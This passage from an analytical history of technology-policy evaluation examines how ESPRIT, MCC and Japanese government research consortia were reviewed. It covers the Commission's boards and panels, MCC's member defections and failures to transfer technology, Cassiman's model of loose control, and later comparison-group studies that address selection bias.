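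An engineer could check some of those objectives, such as chips that ran at 5 to 10 GHz and had more than 10,000 gates (basic switching circuits). Another was "to improve the competitiveness of the microelectronics industrial sector", with no figure, date or rival to measure it against.

The Commission also organised the evaluations. It had to show its plans to a committee of two representatives from each member state, chaired by a Commission official. If the committee disagreed, the question went to the Council, and if the Council did not act within two months, the Commission could go ahead. In practice the Commission chose the reviewers too. It appointed the board that reported in 1989 and initiated the 1992 review, and the research commissioner, Édith Cresson, asked for the 1997 assessment. As with Alvey, this did not guarantee a favourable review.

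### The 1985 Board and the renewal of 1988

The ESPRIT Review Board, which the Council called an "independent high-level body", reported in October 1985, twenty months after ministers had adopted the programme. ESPRIT gave participants grants on condition that they worked together. According to the European Commission's *Esprit The first phase* (1987), the Board found that participants in every member state thought the programme had been highly successful in getting large and small organisations, and industry and universities, to work together.

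The Board also concluded that ESPRIT was moving faster than expected and well on the way to meeting its original objectives. It advised the Community to keep to pre-competitive research, regroup the research areas and give more attention to projects that combined several technologies.

The Board could not have known much about progress toward the objectives. The oldest pilot projects were about two years old when it reported, and *The IT Revolution and Europe* (Santangelo 1997) lists 180 projects from 1983 to 1985, 78 of which date from 1985. The Commission later observed that most patents come four to five years into a research project.

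In April 1986 the Council of Ministers welcomed the progress on cooperation but asked the Commission for more information on five subjects: the likely economic impact, the size and make-up of the consortia, the costs and benefits of different rates of subsidy, the supply of researchers, and the problems of small firms. In Britain the House of Lords (1985) had already debated a report on ESPRIT by its European committee.

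The Commission itself reported to the Council in December 1986. It relied on 200 reports by technical experts, who checked each project every six months. The Commission later said that ESPRIT had pioneered this practice among publicly funded research programmes. Of 201 projects, 179 were on schedule, 14 were three to six months late and 8 were more than six months late. There were 240 industrial partners, 130 of them with fewer than 500 employees, and about 2,900 researchers. These are good management figures for a young programme, but the Commission also claimed a "direct and long-lasting impact" on European industry's technological base, which nobody could have established after three years.

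The Council adopted ESPRIT's second phase in April 1988. In the preamble, which gives the reasons for a European law, ministers repeated the 1985 Board's conclusions, including that the programme was well on the way to its original objectives.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | The Board reports on the first results |
| April 1986 | The Council notes the report and asks five further questions |
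| December 1986 | The Commission answers them |
| April 1988 | The Council adopts the second phase, backdated to December 1987, and cites the Board |
| Spring 1989 | A new board reports on the first phase |

The Council therefore renewed ESPRIT about a year before reviewers could report on the whole of its first phase. Renewing it then was reasonable, because ESPRIT was always meant to last ten years and a gap would have broken up research teams that had only just formed. But those reasons support continuing at the same scale, and the Community more than doubled its contribution, from 750 million to 1,600 million ECU. An early finding that partners were cooperating well and on time is weak support for that increase.

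### The 1989 board and the German government's own check

In September 1989 the Commission sent the Council and Parliament a 41-page *review to assess the performance and results of the programme ESPRIT* (European Commission, 1989). An international board made the assessment, and its German member was Professor Ruge, who directed a Fraunhofer institute for solid-state technology. The assessment was positive, and the German federal government endorsed it in a report to the German parliament (Bundesregierung, 1990).

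The Bundestag asked for the German report in January 1984, a month before the Council adopted ESPRIT, and set its own criteria of growth, jobs and data protection. No other early review of ESPRIT used criteria that an outside body had set before the programme started.

The government could apply the tests only in part. It estimated direct employment from project spending. The first phase paid out 300 million marks a year, which participants matched, bringing the total to 600 million. The German partners' share was 21 per cent, or 126 million, which at 250,000 marks per person-year comes to about 500 jobs. The same method gave about 1,200 jobs for the second phase.

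Most of that increase arises because the government spread the first phase's money over five years but the second phase's over two and a half, the average length of a project. If it had used five years for both, the second figure would be about 600. Both estimates also count the firms' own half of the money, which is right only if the firms would have spent none of it without ESPRIT. If they would have spent all of it anyway, the first phase supported about 250 German jobs, not 500. The government thought the indirect effects on employment mattered more, but said that nobody could quantify them or separate them from everything else in the economy. It conceded that data protection was not one of ESPRIT's prominent aims.

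The report also contains evidence on additionality, although it is not presented as such. Because ESPRIT now covered them, Germany had sharply cut or ended national support for office systems, workstations, computer-aided design and peripherals. Some Community money therefore replaced German money, much as it replaced British money under the Treasury's rule. Germany took up newer subjects instead, including parallel computing, artificial intelligence and photonics. An estimate of what ESPRIT added to European research would have to subtract the national grants that governments withdrew, then add back any new research they funded with the savings.

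The government's one serious criticism was that ESPRIT had too many projects, each too narrow, for a programme of its size to have the intended strategic effect. It suspected that this resulted from trying to satisfy every member state.

### Counting results in 1992

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Second Framework Programme for Research and Technological Development* (April 1992) covered the Community's overall research plan for 1987 to 1991, in which ESPRIT accounted for 1,600 million of the 5,396 million ECU. Officials drew on reports by independent panels where these existed, and otherwise on consultants' studies and internal reviews. They used four criteria: results against objectives and cost, success in mobilising the intended firms and researchers, fit with the way technology was developing, and efficient management. Many of the projects were still running, and few of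 the finished ones had been evaluated.

The European Commission counted 495 major results from ESPRIT, up from 313 a year earlier. Of these, 270 had led to products or services, 167 were tools or methods and 58 had gone to standards bodies. A few months later, the Commission's *Specific research and technological development programme in the field of information technology* (1992) put the total at 721. The count was cumulative, so it could only rise. The Commission gave no threshold for "major", so a machine that led the world market and a software tool adopted by a handful of firms could each count as one result.

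The disappointments it listed are more informative. ESPRIT was dropping knowledge engineering, the building of programs from human expertise, because it had not matured as fast as planners had expected. The same technology had disappointed DARPA. ESPRIT was also dropping bipolar chips, a very fast type for which the 1988 annex had set some of its most precise targets. The Commission wrote that the technology was world class but that the market for it had declined. American companies were the first to sell two of ESPRIT's software products, an operating system called CHORUS and a common framework for programming tools called PCTE. These sales were a spillover from ESPRIT, but not the kind the Council had meant to fund.

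The Commission found four weaknesses in the Framework Programme: firms made too little use of the results, projects took too little account of users, procedures were slow, and too little effort went into training and researchers' mobility. It called the programme's effect on economic performance "very difficult to measure".

An outside board, the Information and Communications Technologies Review Board, reported in mid-1992 on ESPRIT and two related programmes, RACE for telecommunications and DRIVE for road transport. A former director of Philips chaired the board, which included representatives of Fiat, IBM and Daimler Benz. According to CORDIS's *Commission reply to criticism of ESPRIT, RACE and DRIVE*, the board recommended that the Community end all three programmes and replace them with new research, though it did not dispute the value of some projects.

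ESPRIT's director, Jean-Marie Cadiou, gave a much milder summary in the annual report. He wrote that the board had found good technical results, and that the great majority of industrial participants had reported a significant contribution to new products. He acknowledged that the board wanted fewer areas of research and closer links between research and product development, especially in large companies, but he left out the advice to end the programme.

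When a member of the European Parliament asked how the Commission would respond, Martin Bangemann, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that its plans for the fourth Framework Programme already reflected the recommendations "to a large degree". The plans concentrated on fewer technologies with clearer links to applications, and included a scheme to spread good practice in software. CORDIS's *ESPRIT report 1993/94* records more than 100 pilot experiments and publicity projects under that scheme, chosen from over 980 proposals. The board changed what ESPRIT did, but the programme continued under its old name for a fourth phase, from 1994 to 1998, with 2,035 million ECU.

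### The founder's panel of 1997

For the fourth Framework Programme, the law required independent experts to assess the previous five years before the Commission proposed the next programme. Roberto Carneiro, a former Portuguese education minister, led the panel on ESPRIT, according to Chassériaux in *Long Term Research in ESPRIT*. The European Commission's *Esprit Review Board 1996 Report* (1996) is apparently this panel's work. The ESPRIT panel's findings went to a panel of eleven experts assessing all Community research.

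Étienne Davignon chaired that wider panel. As a commissioner he had been ESPRIT's main founder, and he was by then president of a large Belgian holding company. The other members included a former director-general of the Commission, senior managers from Nokia and the Italian group Finmeccanica, a Greek junior minister and a former British chief scientist. The panel read assessments of all 18 specific programmes and more than 100 submissions about the next Framework Programme, and interviewed programme directors and panel chairmen.

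The European Commission's *5-Year Assessment of the European Community RTD Framework Programmes* (1997) concluded that the Framework Programme "lacks focus and is underachieving". It raised no major concerns about the quality of the research. It blamed the programme's structure, in which governments had to agree unanimously and so produced a collection of national and sectoral wishes. It recommended that ministers decide by qualified majority, that the Commission hold back part of the budget for new needs, and that programme managers take responsibility for getting results used. It also recommended that projects be required to show scientific excellence, social and economic relevance, and some benefit from being done at European level.

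Davignon's involvement evidently did not make the panel lenient, and it probably influenced the panel's recommendations more than its criticism. The members said they were convinced of what science and technology could do for Europe, and they asked how to run Community research better, not whether it should continue. They also advised Europe to build on its strengths instead of "catching up", although ESPRIT had been created to catch up.

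This assessment also had to serve as the final evaluation of the third Framework Programme, which had included ESPRIT's third phase, but it met that requirement only formally. The panel wrote that it had geared its advice to the future "rather than offering a detailed evaluation of the past", and left the review of the past five years to a short annex on the whole Framework Programme.

The European Commission's (1994) proposal for the fourth phase provided for a final evaluation comparing results with the objectives of that decision. CORDIS's *ESPRIT programme* describes the full system as yearly monitoring, an assessment every five years and a final evaluation of each programme. This system was thorough, but it tied each final evaluation to the latest objectives and didn't oblige anyone to return to what the Commission had promised in 1984.

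### Learning, or a change of target

Those objectives had moved a long way by then, and so had the tests that reviewers applied.

| Review | What it mainly looked for |
|---|---|
| Board, 1985 | Cooperation across borders, and a good start |
| Commission, 1986 | Projects on schedule, and possible industrial uses |
| Commission, April 1992 | Technical results, and whether firms exploited them |
| Board, mid-1992 | Contribution to products, and a narrower focus |
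| Davignon panel, 1997 | Relevance to society and the economy, and the benefit of acting at European level |

ESPRIT began by helping computer and chip makers develop technology. By the late 1990s it was also trying to get industry in general to adopt new technology quickly, and many projects brought users and suppliers together.

The programme changed partly because its managers learned from successive reviews, which found that firms did too little with the results. From 1991 applicants had to show "clear market place benefits". In its third phase, ESPRIT supported research on flat screens for a joint venture that had already committed itself to manufacturing them, and left the companies responsible for the factory.

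Spreading computing through industry was a sensible new priority, but it was also convenient, because it spared the Commission from having to say whether the old aim of strengthening European computer makers had failed. The programme could now succeed even if those makers lost ground and every factory bought American machines. The Commission could have given a clear verdict on the old aim in 1992, before the new one replaced it. Instead, it wrote that effects on competitiveness were "problematic" to measure and went on to describe its plans for better exploitation.

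The change also had a drawback. Chassériaux, who worked at the French computing institute INRIA, wrote that measures to spread results now had half as much money as the research projects. University researchers complained that even "long term research" was becoming short term. Chassériaux was not neutral, because his institute depended on such research. But according to the summary in CORDIS's *The "Davignon" Report*, the Davignon panel had also found that the short-term needs of the market had come to dominate.

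### The case against ESPRIT, and the Commission's replies

ESPRIT was open to criticism because its largest beneficiaries had helped to design it. Davignon invited twelve big electronics firms to round tables in 1979 and 1980, and they settled the programme's guidelines. By Santangelo's figures, GEC took part in 39 projects, Bull in 29, Thomson in 26 and Philips in 24. In each of the five largest national groups, the invited firms accounted for 45 to 58 per cent of participation. Of the first 180 projects, 118, or about two thirds, included at least one of the twelve.

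The club's members worked without smaller firms in 36 per cent of projects in 1983, but in only 6 per cent by 1985. By 1992 small and medium-sized firms made up half of ESPRIT's industrial contractors. The Commission saw industry's influence as a strength. Requests for money had risen from four to seven times the available budget, and the Commission named industry's power to choose the research areas as one of the crucial reasons. That is a reasonable explanation, but many firms will apply for a grant that covers half their costs. It is hard to avoid consulting the main firms in an industry about research they will have to use. The problem is that the same firms chose the topics, received the grants and then supplied much of the evidence that the grants had worked.

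In the Commission's 1992 annual report, Cadiou wrote that the largest companies estimated that about 20 per cent of their recent IT products contained technology from ESPRIT, although the programme had paid for only about 2 per cent of their research. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show a tenfold return. A product counted in full if any part of it came from ESPRIT, even one component in fifty, so the estimate is consistent with either a very good programme or a mediocre one. The Community also normally paid only half the cost of the projects, which means that ESPRIT projects took up nearer 4 per cent of the companies' research spending.

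Market figures also supported the critics. Chassériaux described Europe's industry as weak in hardware and software, with a trade deficit equal to a third of its production. In 1995 the Western European market grew by 7.3 per cent, against 12.2 per cent in America and 11.9 per cent in Asia and the Pacific. Europe was behind in using computers too, with 72 personal computers for every 100 office workers against 104 in the United States, so the programme's newer aim was far from being met.

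The Commission replied that research is only one element of competitiveness. It said that prices had collapsed, that even IBM had made a loss, and that European firms faced worse financial conditions and poorer access to foreign markets than their rivals. Oakley had defended Alvey similarly. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that ESPRIT caused no recovery, since a programme that paid for 2 per cent of the big firms' research could hardly outweigh a slump. It is a weaker defence of the original aim, which was to improve Europe's position relative to its competitors, because a worldwide crisis hits them too. The Commission itself wrote that Europe's industry had suffered the most.

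As with Alvey, nobody could say whether the firms would have done worse without the programme, because the reviews did not compare the supported firms and technologies with similar ones outside the programme.

### Did ESPRIT produce the ARM processor?

The first recent success on Cadiou's list was the ARM 610, the microprocessor in the Newton, a pocket computer that Apple had just unveiled. According to the European Commission, the chip was "developed in ESPRIT" by Acorn, a British computer maker owned by Olivetti, and was based mainly on the results of a project named MULTIWORKS. ARM designs later went into most of the world's mobile phones, so the claim, if true, might justify the whole programme.

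ESPRIT cannot have produced the original ARM processor through MULTIWORKS. MULTIWORKS was project 2105, which places it in ESPRIT's second phase, whose projects started in about 1989. Acorn's engineers had their first working ARM chip in April 1985, and Acorn was selling computers built around the design by 1987.

A weaker version of Cadiou's claim may be right, since the ARM 610 was a later member of the family and MULTIWORKS could well have paid for some of the work on it. But by then Acorn, Apple and the chip maker VLSI Technology had set up a separate company, in November 1990, to develop the processor, and Apple had put money into it because it wanted the chip for the Newton. Cadiou mentioned neither fact. To credit ESPRIT with the chip, an evaluator would have to check the project's technical reports to see which features came from MULTIWORKS, then ask whether Apple would have paid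 for them anyway. The Newton, which Cadiou chose as proof, did not go on sale until 1993 and failed. Apple gave it up in 1998, though the chip design succeeded elsewhere.

Another entry on the same list looks stronger. The Dutch firm ASM-L had brought out a machine that printed circuits on silicon with deep ultraviolet light, which the Commission called a direct outcome of project 2048. According to the entry, Zeiss made the lens and Heraeus the lens material in project 5002, and Hoechst and Siemens developed the light-sensitive coatings. ASM-L, now ASML, went on to dominate the world market for such machines. An evaluator could check each of the links between the projects and the machine, and ask the companies' former managers whether they would have built it, and how soon, without the Community's half of the money.

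## MCC: judged by the companies that paid for it, until 2000

No law required anyone to review MCC, the research company that American computer and chip firms had founded to keep up with Japan, whereas European law set dates for reviewing ESPRIT. MCC's member companies judged it by deciding how much to pay and whether to remain members. Each used its own criteria, and few explained their decisions in public.

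### How the members controlled it

According to Lundstrom's *An overview of MCC and its Research*, a briefing from about 1990, each shareholder company owned one share and appointed one director. It had to help pay for at least one research programme and supply at least one researcher to work at MCC or act as a liaison. In return, it could use the results of the programmes it paid for without further fees. Companies that did not want a share could pay a small annual fee to become associates, receive news of the research and have the chance to join individual projects.

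Cassiman (1998), in *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability*, reports that MCC began with 19 possible programmes and kept the four that most members supported. These were computer-aided design (software for designing chips), packaging (ways of housing and connecting chips), software, and advanced computer architecture.

An unhappy member could drop a programme, move down from shareholder to associate, or leave altogether. Members could do this at any time, without waiting for a review, and stopping payment had immediate consequences. But outsiders couldn't tell whether a firm had left because the research was poor or because its own sales had collapsed.

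### Who stayed and who left

The first verdicts on MCC were good, with the trade magazine Electronics (1985) reporting in December 1985 that it was ahead of schedule and that satisfied members were raising their funding. In September 1986 its chief executive, Bobby Inman, announced that he would leave at the end of the year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inman to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort*, directors praised him, but some researchers already felt pressure from member firms to hand over useful technology faster. In January 1987 the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Lockheed, Unisys and Allied-Signal would drop out at the end of that year.

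Some of these companies stayed or came back. Lundstrom's lists from about 1990 include Lockheed as a shareholder and Allied-Signal as an associate, so Lockheed had either changed its mind or returned. Unisys must also have returned, because a 1995 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, records that it had not renewed its membership. Staying a member did not always mean that a company was satisfied. Honeywell was still a shareholder in 1992, but one of its vice-presidents later told Texas Monthly that the company had spent more than $16 million on MCC in the early years and "didn't get anything for it".

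The financial data are a better guide. The table combines figures from the newspaper, Lundstrom, Texas Monthly's article and *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992), a National Academies report by a panel on federal technology policy.

| Date | Members | Annual budget or revenue | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | 21 companies | Not given | 454 | Los Angeles Times |
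| About 1990 | 20 shareholders, 20 associates | Not given | More than 400 | Lundstrom |
| 1992 | 21 shareholders, 35 associates | About $55 million | Not given | National Academies |
| About 1994 | About 20 shareholders, plus associates | About $40 million, down from a peak of $70 million | Not given | Texas Monthly |

The number of members grew while the budget shrank, because the new members were mostly associates, who paid little. MCC also turned to government contracts, which by about 1994 supplied almost 40 per cent of its budget, leaving roughly $24 million a year from companies. Werner (1994), in *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*, puts peak private support at more than $60 million a year, so it had fallen by about three fifths. The price of a share also fell, to $250,000, after briefly rising from $500,000 to $1 million.

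By the late 1990s companies were joining MCC project by project. Texas Instruments signed up for one project and Southwestern Bell withdrew from another (Federal Register, 1998). MCC had once admitted only North American firms, but its new participants included Telefónica of Spain and Nokia of Finland (Federal Register, 1999). On 13 March 2000 MCC notified the government that both had left, along with Schlumberger and Southwestern Bell. In the same notice, published on 29 June, it still described its membership as open (Federal Register, 2000). MCC closed that year, and nobody outside the consortium could require a final account of what its 18 years of research had achieved.

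### Why members did not use the results

David Gibson of the University of Texas and Everett Rogers, a specialist in how innovations spread, wrote the main outside study, a book published in 1994. According to the description of the book, *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, by the IC2 Institute, the university institute where Gibson worked, they asked whether competing companies can work together and whether a consortium can pass its findings to its members. They had good access to MCC, since they could quote its first head of personnel on early hiring and Gibson had already studied the company for years through interviews, records and a survey. He was not entirely detached, because his university had helped to bring MCC to Austin.

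Gibson's earlier papers explain what he counted as technology transfer. Gibson, Smilor and Avery (1989), in *R&D consortia and technology transfer*, treated it as an exchange between MCC's researchers and people inside the companies, and looked at how the exchange happened, who started it and whether it continued. By that standard, mailing a company a report hardly counted as transfer. They also found that MCC and its members used different criteria to evaluate research. Smilor and Gibson (1991), in *Technology transfer in multi-organizational environments*, named four factors as most important: communication, distance, motivation and "equivocality", roughly how open a technology is to different interpretations.

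Texas Monthly's interviews include examples of these problems. Gibson described an employee who read an MCC report, wanted to talk to the researchers and could not get the money to travel from Dallas to Austin. When companies sent someone to review the work, they often sent one of their own researchers, who wondered why MCC was getting money that could have gone to him. The companies were rivals, so they hesitated to describe their technical problems in detail. From 1985 to 1988, MCC wrote about 70 per cent of its chip-design software in LISP, a programming language that none of its members adopted.

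The founders had foreseen the difficulty and planned for members to lend staff who would learn the technology and take it back to their companies. But the companies offered people they could spare, and Inman preferred to hire better ones. Estimates of how many staff came from members differ. Inman said that 90 per cent of the researchers came from outside. Figures that Cassiman quotes from Gibson and Rogers imply that about 15 per cent of the scientists in 1986 came from shareholder companies, while the Los Angeles Times put the members' share of all employees at 35 per cent. Even the highest figure is low compared with SEMATECH, a chip-manufacturing consortium in the same city with a similar structure, whose members had supplied about two thirds of its 335 professional and technical staff in March 1991, according to the National Academies. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing equipment that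 its members already used, which probably made transfer easier whoever did the work.

Werner ran technology transfer for MCC's computer-aided design programme from 1984 to 1990, so he was partly explaining the failure of his own work. He blamed researchers for following their own interests and consulting the companies too late. He also wrote that members had expected "leverage" of 5:1 or 10:1, presumably meaning access to five or ten dollars' worth of research for each dollar they paid. A firm could get that leverage and still lose money. If ten firms each pay $1 million towards a $10 million programme, a firm breaks even only if it can use a tenth of the research, valued at cost. If it also has to spend $500,000 of its own to adapt the results, it needs to use 15 per cent. This extra cost is hard to avoid, since firms must do some research of their own to absorb what a consortium produces,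 according to *Collaborative R&D*, a review of American policy in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

According to Werner, members began to seriously question their return in 1987 and 1988. That was four or five years after the research started, and earlier than the Commission's finding that ESPRIT's firms made too little use of results. Besides MCC's failings, members were thinking about the collapsing mainframe market, in which many had invested heavily. Gibson thought it was easier for a company to cut its payments to MCC than to dismiss its own employees.

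MCC responded by moving closer to the market. Its charter had stressed risky projects lasting six to ten years, but the National Academies found in 1992 that MCC was increasingly emphasising short-term projects and small improvements, and had expanded into quality assurance and marketing. Craig Fields, who took over in 1990, tied employees' pay to how satisfied the member companies were. MCC continued some long-term work, and went on funding Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense for computers, for ten years.

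SEMATECH went further and calculated a return on investment for every programme. The average was above four to one, according to the National Academies' *Technology Transfer in the United States*. A consortium's estimate of its own returns deserves some scepticism, but having one for each programme made it easier to stop the weak ones. The National Academies noted that senior managers in the member companies were more willing to stop programmes than the engineers, who tended to believe that a little more time would solve the problem.

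### Whether weak control had a purpose

Werner and the Honeywell executive both assumed that members should have controlled the research more closely. Cassiman argued that loose control can be a consortium's main advantage. Good researchers want to choose their own projects, and universities let them. A company may promise the same freedom, but once a researcher has joined, the company gains by redirecting the work towards its products. Researchers expect this, so the best ones stay away. A consortium's promise is easier to believe because no member has much reason to interfere.

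In Cassiman's model, each of *n* member firms can spend money finding out which project would be most profitable for them. If they find out, the board overrules the researchers, and otherwise it accepts what they propose. Each firm pays for its own checking but gets only 1/*n* of the gain, so it goes on checking until

P′ × (1 − α)G / n = β

P is the probability that the board learns enough to overrule the researchers, and P′ is how much one more unit of checking raises that probability. G is the value of the firms' preferred project, α is the probability that the researchers would have chosen that project anyway, and β is the cost of a unit of checking. When *n* rises, each firm's share of the gain falls and the firms together check less.

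As an invented example, suppose (1 − α)G is 16 times β and P = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the total amount of checking. Then P′ = e^(−x), so the condition gives e^(−x) = n/16 and P = 1 − n/16. A single firm would overrule its researchers 94 per cent of the time, a group of four firms 75 per cent and a group of eight 50 per cent.

Cassiman tested the idea against staff turnover at MCC. Under Inman, when top executives dealt with the consortium, about 3 per cent of researchers left each year, compared with 10 per cent at the average American company. Inman's successor, Grant Dove, wanted the members' divisions to value the research, and authority over MCC passed to divisional managers. These managers knew better which projects would suit them, which in the model means a lower β and more interference. Turnover rose to 20 per cent. It reached 30 per cent in 1990, when Fields began treating each programme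 as a separate profit centre, and settled at about 17 per cent once researchers could start their own companies with unwanted technology.

The pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The model's central claim is about the number of members, but the number of shareholders stayed near 20 throughout. Cassiman explains the changes through β and α, which he did not measure, and suggests that α fell under Fields because turnover rose. Fields arrived in mid-1990, so he can hardly be responsible for all of that year's figure. Researchers may also have left because the money was running out. Turnover doesn't measure ability, since the people who left may have been better or worse than those who stayed.

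The model also assumes that members benefit from good research once it exists, but at MCC that step failed. Cassiman is probably right that freedom attracted talented people, since 90 per cent of the candidates who visited Austin accepted their offers. But if each of 20 firms relied on the others to watch the research, each was less likely to read the reports or find a use for them. The arrangement that protected the researchers' freedom may therefore have made the members poor evaluators of the research.

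### What the members had no reason to count

A company deciding whether to renew its funding of MCC considers only the benefits it receives itself. *Collaborative research as a function of proximity, industry, and company* (Gibson, Kehoe and Lee, 1994) examined the papers that MCC's researchers published with people elsewhere. The researchers collaborated more often with academics than with companies, and more often with non-shareholders than with shareholders. Shareholders could reasonably see this as giving away research they had paid for, whereas a government would count it in MCC's favour. Co-authorship exaggerates the role of academics, however, because they publish far more than company engineers.

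The members also turned down work that others wanted. Katherine Hammer developed software at MCC for moving data between incompatible databases, but none of the companies that had paid for it would bring it to market. She left to found Evolutionary Technologies, which had sales of $3.5 million in its first full year and twice that in its second. By late 1994 there were four such companies, according to Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots*. These companies suggest that large firms can misjudge individual technologies, which is what Luukkonen meant by "strategic blind spots". Their sales were small beside the hundreds of millions that members had invested, so they did not prove the members wrong about MCC as a whole.

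Fields set up a subsidiary, MCC Ventures, to commercialise research from inside and outside the consortium. Its first outside partner was a small chip firm accused of using a competitor's secrets. In 1994 a jury awarded the competitor more than $26 million in damages against MCC, which later settled for an undisclosed sum. By then board members were complaining that MCC was losing good people to Ventures, and Fields had resigned. His successor, John McRary, dissolved the subsidiary.

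MCC also trained researchers, a benefit its members had little reason to count. When a researcher took ten years of experience to a new employer, it was a loss for the member companies. Nobody seems to have tracked where departing researchers went, so the high turnover of the 1990s appears in the record only as a problem.

### How Texas and Congress judged their own support

Besides the cheap building, Texas had won MCC with subsidised mortgages for employees and the use of company jets. Nobody specified what the state should get in return. MCC's spokesman told Texas Monthly that there had been no clear idea of what to expect, and two members of the team that had courted MCC recalled that MCC officials had promised only good publicity. One of the two, the former governor Mark White, judged the publicity alone "worth all the money expended". He was assessing his own deal, by a standard that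 was very easy to meet.

White's stronger argument is that MCC made Austin known. Almost the same team later won SEMATECH for Austin, and more chip manufacturers and suppliers followed. In 2018 Gibson called MCC an "inflection point" for the city, according to the IC2 Institute. MCC's arrival very likely helped, but Austin had attracted its first chip manufacturer in 1974 and already had a large university. Estimating the benefit would require comparing Austin with similar cities that did not get MCC, such as San Diego, the runner-up. And if SEMATECH would otherwise have gone to another state, Texas gained jobs but the country as a whole may have gained none.

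Congress helped by passing the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984. Before then, a company that successfully sued rivals for illegal collaboration could collect three times its losses. The act limited this to the actual loss for ventures that registered with the government. MCC registered on 21 December 1984. The law may have reassured its members, but MCC's research was under way by late 1983, which does not support Texas Monthly's claim that Congress had to rewrite the law to make room for the consortium.

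To keep the protection it gained by registering, MCC had to report changes in its membership, and those notices are the best public record of who left during its last years. The government does not seem to have used them for evaluation. Issues in Science and Technology found that officials had made surprisingly little effort to evaluate the 1984 law or the other policies that encouraged joint research. The usual evidence of success was the number of registered ventures, which the National Academies put at 575 by the end of 1995. Registering was an easy way to reduce a legal risk, so the total must include some ventures that, like MCC, would have existed without the law.

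## Later studies with comparison groups and longer time spans, 1998 to 2026

Most evaluators in the 1980s and 1990s had no measured counterfactual for MCC and the four government programmes, and many reported too early to see what became of the research. Later researchers tried to fix the first problem by comparing firms inside and outside consortia. Japan's economy ministry addressed the second by routinely reviewing projects years after they had ended.

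### Selection bias

Comparing participating firms with others is difficult because officials do not choose participants at random. In *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, an overview of work on Japanese consortia, Sakakibara notes that governments try to attract firms with strong research programmes to get the most from their subsidies. Such firms would probably have done better than the others anyway, so crediting the programme with the whole difference introduces *selection bias*.

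Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry invites the ten best research firms in an industry of twenty.

| Invented figures | Patents per firm, year before | Patents per firm, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen firms | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| Ten other firms | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Difference | 20 | 22 | +2 |

An evaluator who compares the two groups only at the end will find that the chosen firms have 22 more patents each than the others. One who follows only the chosen firms, as Alvey's evaluators did, will find that they gained 6 each. But the other firms gained 4 each without any help, perhaps because the whole field was advancing, so the programme's effect looks closer to 2 patents per firm.

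Even the estimate of 2 may be too high. It is right only if the chosen firms would also have gained 4 without the programme, and they might have gained more. For example, if a ministry picks firms that have just hired a brilliant team, those firms will do well whether or not its programme helps them.

### Japan's consortia from 1959 to 1992

The economists Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara made the best-known attempt to deal with this problem. Even MITI, the ministry that sponsored the most consortia, kept no complete record of them, so Sakakibara assembled one. It covers 237 government-sponsored consortia and 1,171 companies, many of which joined several consortia.

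*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), the first large statistical study of these consortia, found that firms that took part often spent more on research and got more out of it. By Sakakibara's account, joining one more project a year raised a firm's patents per dollar of research spending by 4 to 8 per cent. The rise in spending suggests that the consortia added to private research instead of replacing it, which was the main worry about input additionality in the 1980s.

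The two economists reduced selection bias in three ways. They compared each firm's patenting before, during and after a consortium, which accounts for strengths the firm already had. They used firms that had not taken part as a control group. And because many firms joined several consortia, they could compare how the same firm did in different ones. These methods control for anything about a firm that stays constant, but work less well for things that change, such as the newly hired team.

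The estimate also does not show why the consortia helped. Japan introduced a legal form for research associations in 1961, partly as a substitute for subsidies to single companies, and from then on a firm had to join a consortium to get a large subsidy. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the money, and a grant without a consortium might have produced it too.

Branstetter and Sakakibara's second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, is more useful to anyone designing a programme. They counted the patents that members took out in the technologies each consortium was meant to advance. Consortia did better when their members already worked on similar technologies, judging by the firms' existing patents. There was weaker evidence that they did worse when members sold competing products. Both results fit the theory that firms gain most from joint research when they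 can understand each other's work, but lose some of that gain if they then compete with each other. They also fit what happened in Alvey and MCC, where rival firms were reluctant to share what they knew.

Consortia were most effective when they concentrated on basic research. That seems to contradict Tim Ray, the Alvey evaluator, who thought Japan's more successful joint projects had worked closer to the market. Both may be right, because Ray was thinking of products and the economists were counting patents. The finding is awkward for American policy, however, because firms that led their own consortia chose the kind of work for which a consortium seems to help least. *Issues in Science and Technology* reported that industry-led consortia seldom do long-range research, and that most of them, including SEMATECH, worked to a horizon of three to five years.

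In separate work on the same firms, Sakakibara found that members raised their research spending more when a consortium combined different kinds of technical knowledge, because they had more to learn from one another. A ministry would choose firms with different expertise if it wanted to stimulate spending, but similar firms if it wanted patents in a chosen field.

Sakakibara collected 398 questionnaires from senior research managers whose companies had taken part, and their views were less favorable than the statistical results. They valued the training of researchers and a greater awareness of research in general, rather than products, and they did not think the consortia had been critical to their competitive position. She also found no clear link between consortia and the competitiveness of whole industries. This was a sobering result, since other countries had copied the Japanese model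 largely because of one celebrated project on chip manufacturing in the 1970s.

Sakakibara's list covers every government-sponsored consortium she could identify, so it presumably includes the Fifth Generation project, but an average over 237 consortia is weak evidence about any one of them. Patents are also a poor measure of a project whose most praised results were software that the ministry gave away. Before 1990, the government often assigned a consortium's patents to the consortium rather than to its members, according to *The Effect of Participation in Government Consortia on the R&D Productivity* (Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura, 2008). Counting the members' patents would then miss many of the inventions made inside the consortium.

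### Twelve robot consortia

Lechevalier and his colleagues applied similar methods to a single field, studying 12 government consortia for robot technology. They used 13,711 patents that 316 Japanese companies had applied for between 1991 and 2004. Their figures show how large selection bias can be. Firms that had taken part in a consortium averaged 152 robot patents each, compared with 29 for other firms. Only 94 of all the patents came directly out of the consortia, so the consortia can hardly have caused the gap. Big companies such as Hitachi and Toshiba did more robot research and also joined more projects.

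The researchers therefore compared each firm with itself over time, and measured the quality of its patents instead of counting them. Their main measure was the number of *claims*, the separate statements in a patent that define what it protects. They reported that having taken part in one more consortium raised a firm's total claims by 2.3 per cent on average, or by 13 per cent if they left out firms that never took part in any.

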